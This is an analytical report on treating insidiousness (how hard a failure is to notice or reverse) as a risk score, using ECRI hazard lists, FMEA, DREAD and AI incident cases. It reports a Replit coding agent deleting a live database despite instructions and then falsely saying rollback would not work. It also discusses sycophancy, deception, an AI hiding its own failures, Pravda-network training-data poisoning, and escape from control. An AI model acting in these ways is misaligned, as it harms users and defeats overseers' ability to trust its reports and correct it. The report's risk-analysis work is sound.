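# Insidiousness as a Separate Score in Ranking AI Failures

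## Ranking hazards by severity and likelihood, and where insidiousness comes in

Risk ranking means putting the possible failures of a technology in order, so that the people responsible for it know which to deal with first. Most methods use two scores: how much harm a failure does, and how likely it is. Failures that tie on both can still differ a good deal. Suppose a hospital's safety committee is comparing a sudden loss of electronic patient records with a wrong dose setting on a radiotherapy machine. The committee expects each about once in ten years and estimates that each would seriously injure one patient for every day it lasted, so the two rank equally on likelihood and on severity per day. But everyone in the building knows about the lost records within minutes, and technicians restore them by the next day, after one patient has been injured. The machine with the wrong setting seems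 to run normally, and a physicist finds the error three months later, after it has injured about ninety patients.

Those figures are only illustrative, but the dose error is a real kind of failure. It headed *Top 10 Health Technology Hazards for 2011* (2010), part of an annual series from ECRI Institute, an American patient-safety nonprofit now called ECRI. The list describes the consequences of such errors as "rarely immediately apparent", so a patient may receive the wrong dose repeatedly before a clinical review finds the error. By then the damage "can't be undone". Insidiousness, as used here, refers to two separate problems, that nobody sees the error while it is happening and that nobody can repair the harm afterwards.

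ECRI defines a hazard as a fault in a device or system, a feature of its design, or a way of using it that could put patients or users at risk in some circumstances. A failure mode is one particular way a system can go wrong. The radiotherapy machine's dependence on a setting that staff type in by hand would be a hazard, and a dose ten per cent too high for every patient would be a failure mode. Severity is how much harm a failure does, but the term is unclear without a unit (per occurrence, per day or in total). Likelihood is how often a failure happens, or the probability that it will.

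A risk matrix is a grid with severity on one axis, in steps such as negligible, minor, moderate, major and catastrophic, and likelihood on the other, from rare to almost certain. A committee places each failure mode in a cell, and the colour of the cell, usually green, amber or red, gives its priority. Many organisations also number the steps from one to five and multiply the two numbers, so a failure with severity 4 and likelihood 2 scores 8 out of 25.

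The lost records and the wrong dose setting share a cell because the committee scored harm per day. Scoring total harm would have put them in different cells, but the committee would have had to guess how long the wrong setting would run before anyone caught it. That guess is a judgement about how soon people would notice the failure, even if it goes into the severity column. Some engineers keep this judgement separate by giving each failure a third rating for how likely the existing checks are to catch it, as in failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA).

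Hazards are ranked mostly because nobody can fix everything. Rob Schluth, who works on the ECRI list, told the interviewer for *Alarms #1 tech risk despite focus, according to ECRI* (2013) that a hospital has "hundreds of places" to look for potential errors and only so much money and time. AI developers are in the same position, and several of the failures on their lists are hard to notice, including sycophancy, reward hacking and deception. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to please or agree with the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's own interest. Reward hacking is scoring well on the measure that developers use to train or test a model without doing what they meant it to capture. Deception is behaviour that serves some goal by giving people a false belief about the model's actions, abilities or aims.

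### How ECRI draws up its list

ECRI has published its list of ten health technology hazards since 2008. Insidiousness is one of the named criteria for the list, and ECRI partly explains in public how it chooses the hazards.

According to ECRI's *Top 10 Health Technology Hazards for 2026* (2026), the public brief for the current list, ECRI's engineers, scientists, clinicians and safety analysts first nominate hazards from their own work. They investigate incidents, test devices in a laboratory, observe hospital operations, read the literature and talk to clinicians, buyers and suppliers. They also consider thousands of problem reports from the field, and ECRI (2026) has since expanded this reporting to include errors by AI. Only generic hazards qualify, so a defect in one manufacturer's pump is excluded however severe it is.

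Staff from across the organisation and outside advisers then review the nominations. According to ECRI's *Top 10 Health Tech Hazards for 2023*, the reviewers vote for their ten, and an internal committee looks at the votes, debates the merits of each topic and makes the final choice. Schluth said in 2013 that the order of the list rested on "internal judgment".

The brief for 2026 has six criteria for reviewers to weigh.

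| Criterion | What ECRI asks about the hazard |
|---|---|
| Severity | How likely is it to cause serious injury or death? |
| Frequency | How likely is it, and does it occur often? |
| Breadth | Will many facilities meet it, or could its consequences spread to many people? |
| Insidiousness | Is it difficult to recognise? Could it set off a chain of further errors before anyone identifies or corrects it? |
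| Public profile | Will it attract publicity, bad press for a hospital, or the attention of regulators and accreditors? |
| Preventability | Can people take practical steps now to prevent it or reduce the risk, and would awareness help? |

These six questions overlap. ECRI's severity question is about the likelihood of serious injury or death, so it combines the two axes of a risk matrix, severity and likelihood. Breadth and insidiousness also overlap, because an error that sets off others before anyone corrects it will often reach many people. A committee can tolerate this overlap when it draws up a list through discussion, but anyone who scored the six answers and added the scores would count some of the same facts twice.

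ECRI does not add them up. Its rule is that every hazard on the list must be preventable to some degree, and that any one of the other five criteria can then justify including it. This is quite unlike a risk matrix. In a matrix that multiplies, a failure with the top severity of 5 and the lowest likelihood of 1 gets 5 points out of 25, and its rarity holds it down. Under ECRI's rule, rarity need not count against a hazard at all. A problem that is neither frequent nor widespread can go on the list purely because staff would struggle to recognise it. (It can also go on purely because newspapers are likely to write about it, which is a reminder that the list is about where hospitals should direct their attention, and not only about the amount of harm.)

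The rule is also loose. Most nominated device problems will satisfy at least one of the five criteria, and the list has only ten places, so most of the selection happens in the vote and the committee's discussions. Bill Marella of ECRI Institute said that the institute's related list, *Top 10 Patient Safety Concerns for Healthcare Organizations* for 2016, was not "a formulaic algorithm" for picking the most frequent and most severe problems, since most organisations already know what those are. He was defending the choice of newer problems, not hidden ones, but his argument applies to both. A hospital benefits most from entries it would not have listed itself, and those are likely to include failures that its staff have trouble seeing.

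### When difficulty of recognition became a criterion

The early lists did not use insidiousness as a criterion. ECRI Institute's *Top 10 Technology Hazards* (2017), a later web posting of one of the first editions, selected and ranked hazards based on the likelihood and severity of the reports ECRI had received over the year, along with recalls and published literature. It acknowledges that any such list "is arbitrary to a degree".

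ECRI Institute considered insidiousness in its rankings before listing it as a criterion. It put radiation dose errors first in its list for 2011. It conceded that their incidence "appears to be low", though it thought hospitals under-reported them. Problems with clinical alarms, which it described as "all too common", came second. Ranking by frequency alone would have reversed the two. ECRI Institute's reasons for the choice included the delay before anyone notices a dose error, the permanence of the damage, and the narrow margin for error in modern treatment plans.

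A year later, ECRI Institute (2011) gave explicit criteria for the 2012 list. A hazard had to meet at least one of four: it had caused injury or death, had occurred frequently, could affect many people, or had drawn wide news coverage. Hospitals also had to be able to take clear steps against it. In announcing the 2013 list, ECRI Institute (2012) repeated all four criteria and added a fifth, "it is difficult to recognize", so the change came between November 2011 and November 2012. The word "insidiousness" appeared in the brief for the 2014 list.

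ECRI Institute did not explain the addition, but the same announcement includes a likely reason. Three of the ten hazards for 2013 came from health information technology, such as electronic records that put one patient's data in another's file. James Keller, then a vice president at ECRI, warned that failures in these systems could affect many patients "before being noticed". Unlike a broken pump, which is usually a problem at one bedside, a software error can repeat across a whole hospital while every screen looks normal, and a list built on reported injuries would be slow to pick it up.

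It is harder to show that the new criterion changed the ranking, because alarm hazards ranked first for 2012, before the criterion existed, and stayed first for 2013 and 2014.

### Chatbots at the top of the 2026 list

The misuse of AI chatbots in healthcare tops ECRI's list of health technology hazards for 2026. ECRI's 2025 list ranked the risks of AI-enabled health technologies in general first (*Artificial intelligence tops 2025 health technology hazards list*). ECRI had not published a 2027 list by early December 2026.

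ECRI gives several reasons for the 2026 choice. General-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are not regulated as medical devices, and nobody has validated them for healthcare, yet patients and clinicians use them for it. Their answers look authoritative but are sometimes wrong. In the brief, ECRI also cites the models' "predisposition toward pleasing the user" over giving an accurate response, which describes sycophancy without using the word. ECRI's announcement, *Misuse of AI chatbots tops annual list of health technology hazards*, cites an OpenAI figure that more than 40 million people a day turn to ChatGPT for health information.

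It also describes a test in which ECRI's staff asked a chatbot whether they could place the return electrode for electrosurgery over a patient's shoulder blade. (Electrosurgery cuts or seals tissue with electric current, and the return electrode is the pad through which the current leaves the body.) The chatbot's answer was that the placement was appropriate, and following it would have put the patient at risk of burns. Other chatbot answers contained wrong diagnoses, recommendations for unnecessary tests and, in at least one case, invented body parts, all in the tone of a trusted expert.

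The electrode case is good evidence about severity because the advice is specific and the injury is easy to picture. It is much weaker evidence about likelihood, because ECRI's public documents give examples of bad answers but no error rate. The Betsy Lehman Center, a Massachusetts patient-safety agency, also reports in *AI chatbots top ECRI’s list of health technology hazards for 2026*, its account of ECRI's webinar, that ECRI deliberately left products built for health, such as ChatGPT Health and OpenEvidence, out of its tests.

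Some of ECRI's reasons for ranking chatbots first concern insidiousness. Readers are more likely to check an answer that sounds unsure than one that sounds expert. Marcus Schabacker, ECRI's chief executive, said in the webinar that when something seems helpful and definitive, people begin to rely on it "without question". But ECRI's points about 40 million daily users and about burns concern breadth and severity, respectively. The public brief gives no score for any criterion, so nobody outside ECRI can tell how much insidiousness counted towards the ranking, or whether chatbots would have come first without it.

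The second-place hazard also leaves unclear how much weight ECRI gives to insidiousness. It was unpreparedness for "digital darkness", a sudden loss of access to electronic systems and patient information, which is among the easiest hospital failures to notice. Its place below the hidden hazard could mean that ECRI gave the hidden one extra weight, but it also ranked above eight others, some of them much harder to see, such as falsified medical products and poor water quality in instrument sterilisation. In a blog post shortly before the 2026 launch, ECRI said the list was based on potential impact, likelihood and the ability of healthcare organisations to mitigate the hazard, and did not mention insidiousness. ECRI's reviewers probably do consider insidiousness, but the weight they give it may vary from one topic to the next.

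ECRI's definition also doesn't fully cover the radiotherapy case. Its two questions cover the recognition of errors and their spread before correction, but not the harm that remains afterward. In Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA...* (2026), Schabacker urges buyers of AI devices to settle how they will detect failures and who can take a device offline. This is sensible, but switching off a machine that has been giving the wrong dose doesn't help the patients it has already treated. From here on, this report therefore uses insidiousness more broadly than ECRI does, to mean how hard a failure is to notice or to reverse. Difficulty of noticing is how likely a failure is to go unseen, or for how long, given the checks in place and who is looking. Difficulty of reversing is how much of the harm remains, and at what cost, once people have noticed the failure and stopped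 it.

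## How hard a failure is to notice

In the radiotherapy example, the patients could not tell that the dose setting was wrong, and the therapists who ran the machine saw nothing unusual. A physicist with a radiation meter could have found the error in a morning. A score for how hard a failure is to notice therefore means little until someone specifies who would be doing the noticing. ECRI asks whether a hazard is difficult to recognise but does not specify for whom.

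The score also depends on which check someone uses. The same physicist might have seen only a plausible number when reading the machine's log instead of using a meter. The score depends, too, on how early the failure must be caught. A hospital might want to catch a wrong setting before the machine treats anyone, before it injures anyone, or before it does irreversible harm, and these moments can be weeks apart. Clinics usually give radiotherapy in daily sessions over several weeks, so a physicist who finds an overdose in the first week may still be able to compensate by lowering the later doses, but by the last week it is too late.

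With those three things settled, difficulty of noticing is a conditional probability:

U = P(nobody able to act notices before the deadline | the failure has happened, and these checks are in place)

The bar means "given that", so U is a share of the failures that happen, however many there are. Where there is no natural deadline, the time until someone notices is more useful. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, recommend recording both for AI agents, which are models that act through software tools. They would measure the time taken to detect and contain a problem, and the proportion of unsafe actions that a check intercepts before they affect anything outside the system.

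### The detection rating in FMEA

Engineers have scored how hard a failure is to notice for decades, using failure mode and effects analysis. *A Case Study on Improving Intensive Care Unit (ICU) Services Reliability* (Yousefinezhadi, Attar Jannesar Nobari and colleagues, 2016) traces the method to the American army in 1949. NASA and the car industry adopted it later, and a version for hospitals followed in 2002.

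The *TG100 Implementation Guide* from the American Association of Physicists in Medicine (AAPM) explains the procedure with a small example. A team maps a process and asks how each step could go wrong. The step in the example is importing scans into the software that plans a patient's radiotherapy. Someone could import another patient's scans, choose the wrong scan of the right patient, or load a corrupt file. For each failure, the team writes down the likely causes, such as clicking on the wrong name, and the effect on the patient, such as radiation in the wrong place. It then rates severity, occurrence and detection, usually from 1 to 10, and multiplies the ratings to get a risk priority number (RPN). The team sorts the failures by RPN, works on those near the top, and rates them again afterwards.

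Despite its name, a higher detection rating means a failure is harder to detect, and engineers often describe the worst score, 10, as practically undetectable. Huq, Fraass and colleagues (2016), in *The report of Task Group 100 of the AAPM*, call the rating "lack of detectability" and define it as the likelihood that staff will not detect a failure "in time to prevent an event". Unlike many FMEA teams, they also tie each rating to a percentage. Yousefinezhadi and colleagues did the same for two intensive care units in Tehran, but with very different percentages. The table converts theirs from the share of failures caught to the share missed.

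| Detection rating | Share missed, radiotherapy scale (Huq and colleagues) | Share missed, intensive care scale (Yousefinezhadi and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | under 10% |
| 2 | 0.2% | 10–20% |
| 3 | 0.5% | 20–30% |
| 4 | 1% | 30–40% |
| 5 | 2% | 40–50% |
| 6 | 5% | 50–60% |
| 7 | 10% | 60–70% |
| 8 | 15% | 70–80% |
| 9 | 20% | 80–90% |
| 10 | over 20% | over 90% |

A failure that staff miss a quarter of the time gets a 10 on the radiotherapy scale and a 3 on the intensive care scale. "Practically undetectable" is therefore a poor description of a 10 on the radiotherapy scale, because that rating covers everything from failures that staff catch three times out of four to failures they never catch. The scale suits a clinic that wants to distinguish a failure missed once in 10,000 times from one missed once in a hundred, but it is of little use for ranking failures that people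 usually miss, because they all get a 10. *Systematic review of prospective hazard analysis in radiation therapy* found that scales and definitions varied between studies, and warns against using the collected ratings for any analysis.

Huq and colleagues also use inconsistent deadlines for detection. They define the rating by whether staff detect the failure in time to prevent an event, but their percentages refer to failures that go undetected throughout the course of treatment. An error that a therapist spots in the fifth week of six would count as detected under the percentages, even though the patient has already received most of the wrong dose.

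### The rating belongs to the failure and its checks together

Mercolli, Rominger and Shi (2022), in *Towards Quality Management of Machine Learning Systems for Medical Applications*, apply the radiotherapy scale to an invented but realistic workflow in which a model processes a medical scan, for instance by marking tumours, and physicians use the result to choose a treatment. They describe the detection rating as covering a probability of below 0.0001 to above 0.2 that a failure goes undetected. A hardware failure gets a detection rating of 1, because staff would almost certainly notice it. Input outside the range the model can handle gets a 3, because the output will probably look odd. A model that goes wrong on small variations in the scan gets a 10, because the output may look normal.

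The rating of 10 applies before any checks are in place. Once physicians review every scan, the patient gets the wrong treatment only if the model errs and the physician misses the error, so Mercolli and colleagues would lower the rating in a second round of scoring, even though the model is just as unreliable as before. They don't say how far the rating should fall, which would depend on how carefully physicians look at scans that a usually accurate model has already marked.

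Teams rating how hard a failure is to notice have to agree which checks to assume. Huq and colleagues rated every failure as if the clinic had no specific quality checks, because they wanted to design a set of checks from scratch and thought existing ones might be misplaced or ineffective. Yousefinezhadi and colleagues listed the current controls first, then rated detection with those controls in place. In the car industry's 2019 scale, as summarized by the consultancy ProQual, most ratings depend on the type of control, and a 10 means "no control". Rating failures as if there were no checks helps a clinic decide where it needs them. To rank the risks people face today, teams have to assume the checks that are actually in place, working as well as they actually do.

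Adding checks can lower U quickly in theory. If a weekly test catches a fault half the time, and each result is independent of the others, the chance of missing the fault six weeks running is one in 64. But a test that measures the wrong thing will miss the fault every week for the same reason, so repeating it does not lower U. Huq and colleagues advise against relying on a single check, and this example suggests that additional checks should differ from the first.

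### Four reasons why people miss a failure

Two failures can have the same detection rating but need quite different remedies. People mostly miss failures because there is no signal, the signal comes late, they misread it, or something suppresses it.

Bry, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *A technology‐specific risk analysis of surface guided radiation therapy*, give an example of a missing signal. They scored the possible failures of a camera system that tracks a patient's skin during radiotherapy. Some patients with cancer of the left breast hold a deep breath during treatment, partly to spare the heart. If such a patient breathes out during the scan that checks their position, the scan shows the wrong anatomy. The cameras aren't linked to the scanner, so nothing interrupts the scan, and staff find out only if a therapist happens to be watching the breathing trace. The team rated this failure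 9 for detection, the highest score among the nine failures it judged most serious.

AI-written text can similarly lack a signal. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), a classification of failures between people and AI agents, cites a bot that used GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, to answer questions on Reddit for a week before anyone noticed. Readers upvoted its comments as they would a person's. The classification also includes cases where users cannot tell whether an agent retrieved or generated a piece of information, or whether a human has checked it.

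Errors in medicine often show up late because the body reacts slowly. Some radiation damage takes months or years to appear, so a clinic that relied on symptoms would learn of a dose error long after the last session. The placement of a check can also delay detection. Huq and colleagues point out that a single check at the end of a long process may catch an error only after many wrong steps and much wasted work.

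Failures can also go unnoticed because people misread evidence that is available in time. *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions* (Potts and Sudhof, 2026) used a newer model to label 100,000 English-language ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. In one common pattern, which the paper calls the confidence trap, the model gives a wrong answer with complete confidence and the user accepts it. Invented details and real-sounding sources make the answer look better supported than a correct but cautious one. In another pattern, the model answers a slightly different question from the one asked, plausibly enough that the user doesn't object. Sycophancy and reward hacking also lead people to mistake a failure for a success.

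A failure is also hard to notice when something suppresses the warning. The camera system in Bry and colleagues' clinics warns staff when a patient moves too far, but staff can override the warning, and the team rated inappropriate overrides 7 for detection. Staff can also suppress a warning by accident if they pick the wrong template for a patient, because the movement limits may then be too loose to trigger it. The team rated this 8.5. An AI system may itself suppress the signs of its failure, as in deception. Pan and colleagues would therefore put the check on an agent's actions in a separate component that the agent cannot disable or alter.

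A remedy for one reason does not work well for another. Linking the cameras to the scanner would provide the missing signal during the breath-hold scan, but another alarm does not help when a therapist overrides alarms. For overrides, Bry and colleagues' clinics added a weekly review by a physicist. For the wrong template, they had a second person verify the choice.

### What 79 per cent invisible means

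Potts and Sudhof's main result is a good test of the definition because it looks like a direct measurement of U. They found failures in 63 per cent of the conversations. Of those failures, 79 per cent were invisible, 12 per cent were visible and 9 per cent were mixed.

"Invisible" here means that the user gave no overt sign of a problem, so the company running the chatbot couldn't find the failure by looking for complaints. The user may still have noticed it. In the most frequent pattern, the walkaway, the conversation ends abruptly with no explanation, and many of those users may have seen that the answer was useless. In most of the sampled conversations the user sent only one message, which leaves hardly any room to complain. When Potts and Sudhof looked only at longer conversations, the invisible share fell to 50 per cent.

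They also gave 2,000 of the old one-message requests to four newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. The failure rate dropped substantially, but the great majority of the remaining failures were still invisible. The drop is informative. The finding about invisibility is weaker than it sounds, because no real user saw the new answers, so nobody could have objected to them.

For two-year-old models, 79 per cent is a fair estimate of U for a company that waits for users to complain. U is lower for the users themselves, but the study cannot show how much lower. It would be different again for a company that checked answers against sources.

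### Unseen, rare and unexplained failures

An incident log includes only the failures that staff notice, so a common failure that is hard to notice can look rare. Suppose one fault affects 50 of every 1,000 treatments and staff notice a tenth of those cases, while another affects 5 of every 1,000 and staff notice them all. Both appear in the log five times per 1,000 treatments, but the first fault also affects another 45 that nobody knows about.

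Huq and colleagues keep the two apart by scoring occurrence and detection separately, and they describe the product of the two as the probability of undetected occurrence. The separate ratings are worth keeping even when the product is what matters. A better check would find the 45 missing patients, and would be a waste of money for the other fault, where the clinic needs to stop the error from happening in the first place. (How anyone could know about the 45 is a hard problem in its own right.)

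People can also notice a failure without knowing its cause. When the hospital in the earlier example lost its electronic records, everyone knew within minutes, whether or not the technicians could say why. Huq and colleagues mention this as another drawback of checking a process only at the end, since the check may show that something went wrong but not which step was at fault. The same problem arises with AI agents. Pan and colleagues note that monitoring can support a rapid rollback of an agent's actions even though it is still hard to tell from the record what kind of fault occurred and where. Such a failure may well recur until someone finds the cause, but it should not get a high detection rating, because people who know that something is wrong can at least stop using the system.

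### When every case looks ordinary

Slow harm spread over many people is harder to fit into the definition. Suppose a radiotherapy machine gives everyone a dose 7 per cent too high, and this raises the rate of one complication from 10 to 12 per cent. A clinic that treats 200 patients a year should expect 24 complications instead of 20. Chance alone typically moves that number by about four in either direction, so the extra cases don't stand out. A doctor also can't tell from one injured patient that the machine is at fault, because some patients develop the complication at the correct dose.

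A national registry of 20,000 patients treated on machines with the same fault would show about 2,400 complications instead of 2,000. Chance would typically shift the count by only about 42, so the fault would be obvious to anyone who looked. Huq and colleagues' severity scale allows for this kind of harm. It gives dose errors of roughly 5 to 10 per cent a severity of 5 to 8 and describes their effect as "statistically detectable in a large patient population".

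The definition survives, I think most engineers would agree, so long as the thing being scored is the fault and not the individual injury.

U is close to 1 for the treating doctor. It is close to 0 for the registry, though the answer may come years late, and close to 0 on the first day for a physicist who measures the machine's output. Measuring the cause, when that is possible, is much better than waiting for the harm. Pan and colleagues describe a related problem in AI agents. Each step may look ordinary while the whole sequence departs from the authorised task, so a monitor has to examine all the steps together to detect this.

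Moderate errors may even be the most dangerous. Huq and colleagues plot a hypothetical case in which larger dose errors do more harm but are rarer and easier to notice, and the highest RPN falls in the middle of the range. They had no data to draw a real curve, so the plot shows only what could happen. The case is plausible because a clinic that overdosed every patient by 50% would soon notice.

### DREAD, where easy discovery raised the risk

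DREAD, Microsoft's old scheme for ranking software flaws, seems to contradict FMEA directly. The name stands for damage potential, reproducibility, exploitability, affected users and discoverability. University of Wisconsin's *DREAD Threat Modeling* describes how a team scores each category from 0 to 10 and adds up the scores. A flaw that is easy to find scores higher on discoverability, which raises its total, whereas FMEA gives a lower score to a failure that is easy to detect.

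In FMEA, the person who finds the problem is a member of staff who will fix it, whereas in DREAD it is an attacker who will exploit it. The attacker is also looking for a flaw rather than a failure. A security flaw can sit in a program for years without harming anyone, and the failure happens only when somebody exploits it. Discoverability belongs with likelihood, because a flaw that attackers can find easily is more likely to be exploited. Difficulty of noticing would cover how long the software's owner takes to find the flaw or, after an attack, to realise that one has taken place. An attack can be very hard for the owner to notice even if the flaw was easy for attackers to find.

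In Shostack + Friends' *The DREAD Pirates*, the security specialist Adam Shostack argued against scoring discoverability. A flaw's discoverability may be 1 on Monday and 10 on Tuesday because someone has published it. Suppose a team averages the five DREAD scores and fixes everything above 6.5. A flaw with 7 in the other four categories and 1 for discoverability averages 5.8, so the team leaves it alone. After publication it averages 7.6 and needs an urgent fix, although the software hasn't changed. Shostack adds that teams tend to underestimate how easily others can find flaws in their own product. Microsoft repeatedly found that its DREAD scores conflicted with its rules for flaws reported from outside, and it switched to a "bug bar", which sets priority by the type of flaw.

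According to *Keep the numbers meaningful in Security Reviews*, a practitioner's blog post, DREAD's creators advised scoring every flaw 10 for discoverability because someone eventually finds each one. That is prudent, but discoverability then no longer affects the ranking, since every flaw has the same score.

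## How hard a failure is to reverse

Correcting the wrong dose setting in the radiotherapy example would still leave about ninety patients injured. Difficulty of reversing concerns that remainder, and like difficulty of noticing it works as a share:

R = (harm left after repair + cost of the repair) / (harm at the moment people stopped the failure)

An R near 0 means that repair costs little relative to the harm and is nearly complete. R is 1 when none of the harm can be repaired, or when a repair costs as much as the harm it undoes. The formula needs harm and cost in the same unit, which is easy for financial harm but hard for harm to health. Compensation doesn't always reverse a harm. Refunding an overcharge does, because the harm was the missing money, but paying an injured patient moves part of the loss to the hospital without undoing the injury.

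A failure can be hard to notice but easy to reverse, or the other way round.

| | Easy to reverse | Hard to reverse |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to notice** | A coding agent deletes a company's live database, and a rollback restores it | Users of an image generator flood the internet with sexualised pictures of real people |
| **Hard to notice** | A billing system overcharges every customer by a few cents, but keeps a record of each payment | A radiotherapy machine gives the wrong dose for three months |

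The pictures are from a real case. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) includes it among ten incidents used to test a set of reporting criteria. At the peak, users of the chatbot Grok made about 6,700 such images an hour without the consent of the people shown. Noticing something on that scale takes no special monitoring, but the company that runs Grok can't delete the copies that strangers have saved.

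Noticing a failure and reversing it are separate, but late discovery can make reversal harder. As with the radiotherapy overdose, a remedy available early may be gone later. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* similarly says that containment may not work on an AI system that has escaped human control if the system gained significant control over resources before anyone detected the risk. A team that scores R therefore has to state when it assumes people notice the failure. If it assumes late discovery without saying so, the delay counts against the failure in both U and R.

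### The Replit database

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was building an app with Replit's AI coding agent. He had told the agent not to change any code without permission, but it deleted the app's live database anyway.

A missing database is easy to notice, but Lemkin had trouble finding out whether he could get it back. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent first said a rollback would not work in this situation. In posts that LatestLY reproduces, Lemkin repeated the agent's claim that it had destroyed every version of the database, then corrected it: "It turns out Replit was wrong, and the rollback did work."

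Accounts differ on who recovered the data. Fortune describes Lemkin doing it manually, while a news report quoted in *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, a Spanish university blog post, credits Replit. Both agree that it came back. It should not have been a surprise, either. The Stack points out that Replit's quick-start documentation already offered a rollback that covered database changes. R was low all along, then, but Lemkin had reason to think it was close to 1. If he had accepted the agent's answer and started again from nothing, the loss would have been permanent in practice. (The case appears in the AI Incident Database's *Report 5578* (2025) under an incident title that ends in "Loss of Production Data", which would give a reader the same wrong impression.)

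Replit then announced three changes: automatic separation of development and production databases, better rollback, and a mode in which the agent can only plan. Only better rollback makes a deletion easier to reverse. The other two are valuable because they make a deletion less likely, which is scored separately.

Gomez and colleagues kept irreversibility among their criteria but left out the time taken to detect an incident, because they regard it as a property of the monitoring infrastructure and not of the incident. Irreversibility depends on infrastructure too. Lemkin's data was recoverable only because Replit's system stored checkpoints, and the same command on a laptop with no backup would have destroyed the data for good. I don't see how to treat detection time and irreversibility differently. R, like the detection rating in FMEA, describes a failure together with the preparations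 people have made for it. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues similarly, about much larger failures, that people can recover from a loss of control only if systems already exist to absorb the failure, reset and rebuild.

### Four layers of reversal

Restoring a database is a simple repair because nearly all the harm was in the database, but most failures spread further. Gomez and colleagues assess irreversibility in four layers, taken in order: containment, control restoration, technical state restoration and societal state restoration. They leave the full descriptions to a companion paper. Judging by their names, the layers probably cover whether people can stop the harm from spreading, regain control of the system, return it to its earlier condition, and do the same for the people and institutions affected.

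One of their incidents gets harder to reverse at each layer. The Pravda network, a group of more than 280 websites linked to Russian military intelligence, published pro-Kremlin disinformation to get it into the training data of AI models. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, audited ten major chatbots and found that they repeated the network's narratives 33 per cent of the time.

Containment would mean keeping the network's pages out of new training data and the web searches that chatbots run. A developer can block 280 known sites in an afternoon, but the network's operators can register new ones just as quickly, so someone has to keep the list up to date.

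Restoring control is harder. While the false stories are reaching the chatbot, outsiders have some influence over what it tells people, and blocking the original sites doesn't end that influence if other pages have copied the stories. The developer regains control only when it can identify the documents that carry the material, wherever they are hosted. Gomez and colleagues report that intelligence analysts, journalists and media auditors uncovered this group of campaigns, and that nothing in the AI systems' own data would have revealed them.

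Restoring the technical state is a separate problem, because an engineer can't remove a false story about a war from a model by restoring a row, as they could in a database. The developer could retrain the model without the pages, which is expensive, or return to an older model and lose the new one's improvements. It could also train the model to reject the particular stories that auditors have found, which is cheaper but leaves the others in place. If the developer has published the model for download, none of these fixes changes the copies that other people already run.

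A company could in principle search its chat logs for the false answers and send corrections to the people who read them, but some readers will have repeated the story to people who never used the chatbot, and nobody has a list of those people. Articles based on the answers may also end up in the next round of training data, and the developer would then have to contain the failure again.

A single reversibility score would hide most of this. A developer might truthfully say that it can undo the poisoning, meaning that it can restore the technical state, even though the beliefs are the larger part of the harm. Scoring each layer separately, or at least the worst one, avoids this problem. Lemkin's case would score low on every layer, apart from some lost days and perhaps some lost trust in coding agents.

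Repair can also do harm. A blackout that stops a dangerous system within an hour may still disrupt hospitals and water supplies for weeks. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) deals with incidents so severe that authorities might cut off networks or power to contain an AI system, and it counts the damage from those measures as part of what recovery must address. This is why R includes the harm done by the repair.

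### Reversibility in law and company policy

Several rules already use reversibility, but in different ways. Under the EU's AI Act, companies must report "serious incidents", which Article 3(49) defines by four kinds of outcome. The European Commission's draft guidelines, *Bozza di linee guida Commissione UE 23 settembre 2025* (2025), quote them. Only point (b), "a serious and irreversible disruption of the management or operation of critical infrastructure", mentions reversal. Death or serious harm to health, breaches of obligations that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment all count whether or not anyone can repair the harm.

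Because of the "and", point (b) does not apply, on a plain reading, if a faulty AI system blacks out a city for a day and engineers then restore the power, however severe the blackout was. Deaths during the blackout would still count under point (a). According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025), the draft guidelines give the phrase a two-tiered definition, with "serious" tied to an imminent threat.

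The reporting deadline makes point (b) awkward to apply. For the most capable general-purpose models, act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* gives a deadline of two days to report such a disruption or a reasonable suspicion of one. Engineers may not know by then whether the disruption is irreversible, because that depends on whether repairs will work. Lemkin was unsure for a while even though he had a documented rollback feature. Reporting on suspicion helps because a company doesn't have to wait for proof that the damage is permanent.

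Gomez and Machado would go further. In *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, they warn that rules requiring confirmed harm will typically trigger a response only after severe, irreversible harm has spread. Their framework treats the theft of a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, as grounds for immediate escalation. This seems right to me for anything that thieves can copy, because the developer can't take it back and the harm may happen where the developer can't see it.

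Article 7(2) of the AI Act uses reversibility for a different purpose, which is to help decide whether a new use of AI belongs on the Act's high-risk list. Before adding a use, the European Commission must consider, among other things, how easily people can correct or reverse the outcome with the technical solutions available. Outcomes that adversely affect health, safety or fundamental rights do not count as easily reversible. This is a legal presumption, not a measurement, but it is often sensible. If an AI system wrongly stops a family's benefits and the office repays the money a month later, the error looks fully reversed in the records, but the family has still spent a month without money for food.

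Companies can sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to help show that they comply with the AI Act. The Code lists being difficult or impossible to reverse as one of the characteristics that contribute to a risk being systemic, though a risk can be systemic without it.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on dangerous capabilities, is stricter. To get onto its main list, a capability must create a risk that is plausible, measurable, severe, "net new" (not already achievable without frontier AI) and "instantaneous or irremediable". A severe harm must kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cost the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. A risk meets the last criterion if people feel the harm immediately, or if no feasible measure could remedy it. Version 2, from April 2025, appears to be the current text. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting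 its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August 2026 that a new version was on the way, but OpenAI was still applying the framework that September, when it announced in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity.

People get no chance to correct a harm that is instantaneous or has no feasible remedy. A slow, hidden harm fits neither description well, because it isn't instantaneous and a remedy may be feasible for anyone who knew about it. A strict reader could therefore leave it off the list, even though a remedy is no use while nobody knows to apply it. The requirement that a risk be measurable could also exclude hidden failures. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger thezvi objects that a threat has to meet all five criteria before the framework applies. Under ECRI's rule, by contrast, a preventable hazard needs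 to meet only one of the other five.

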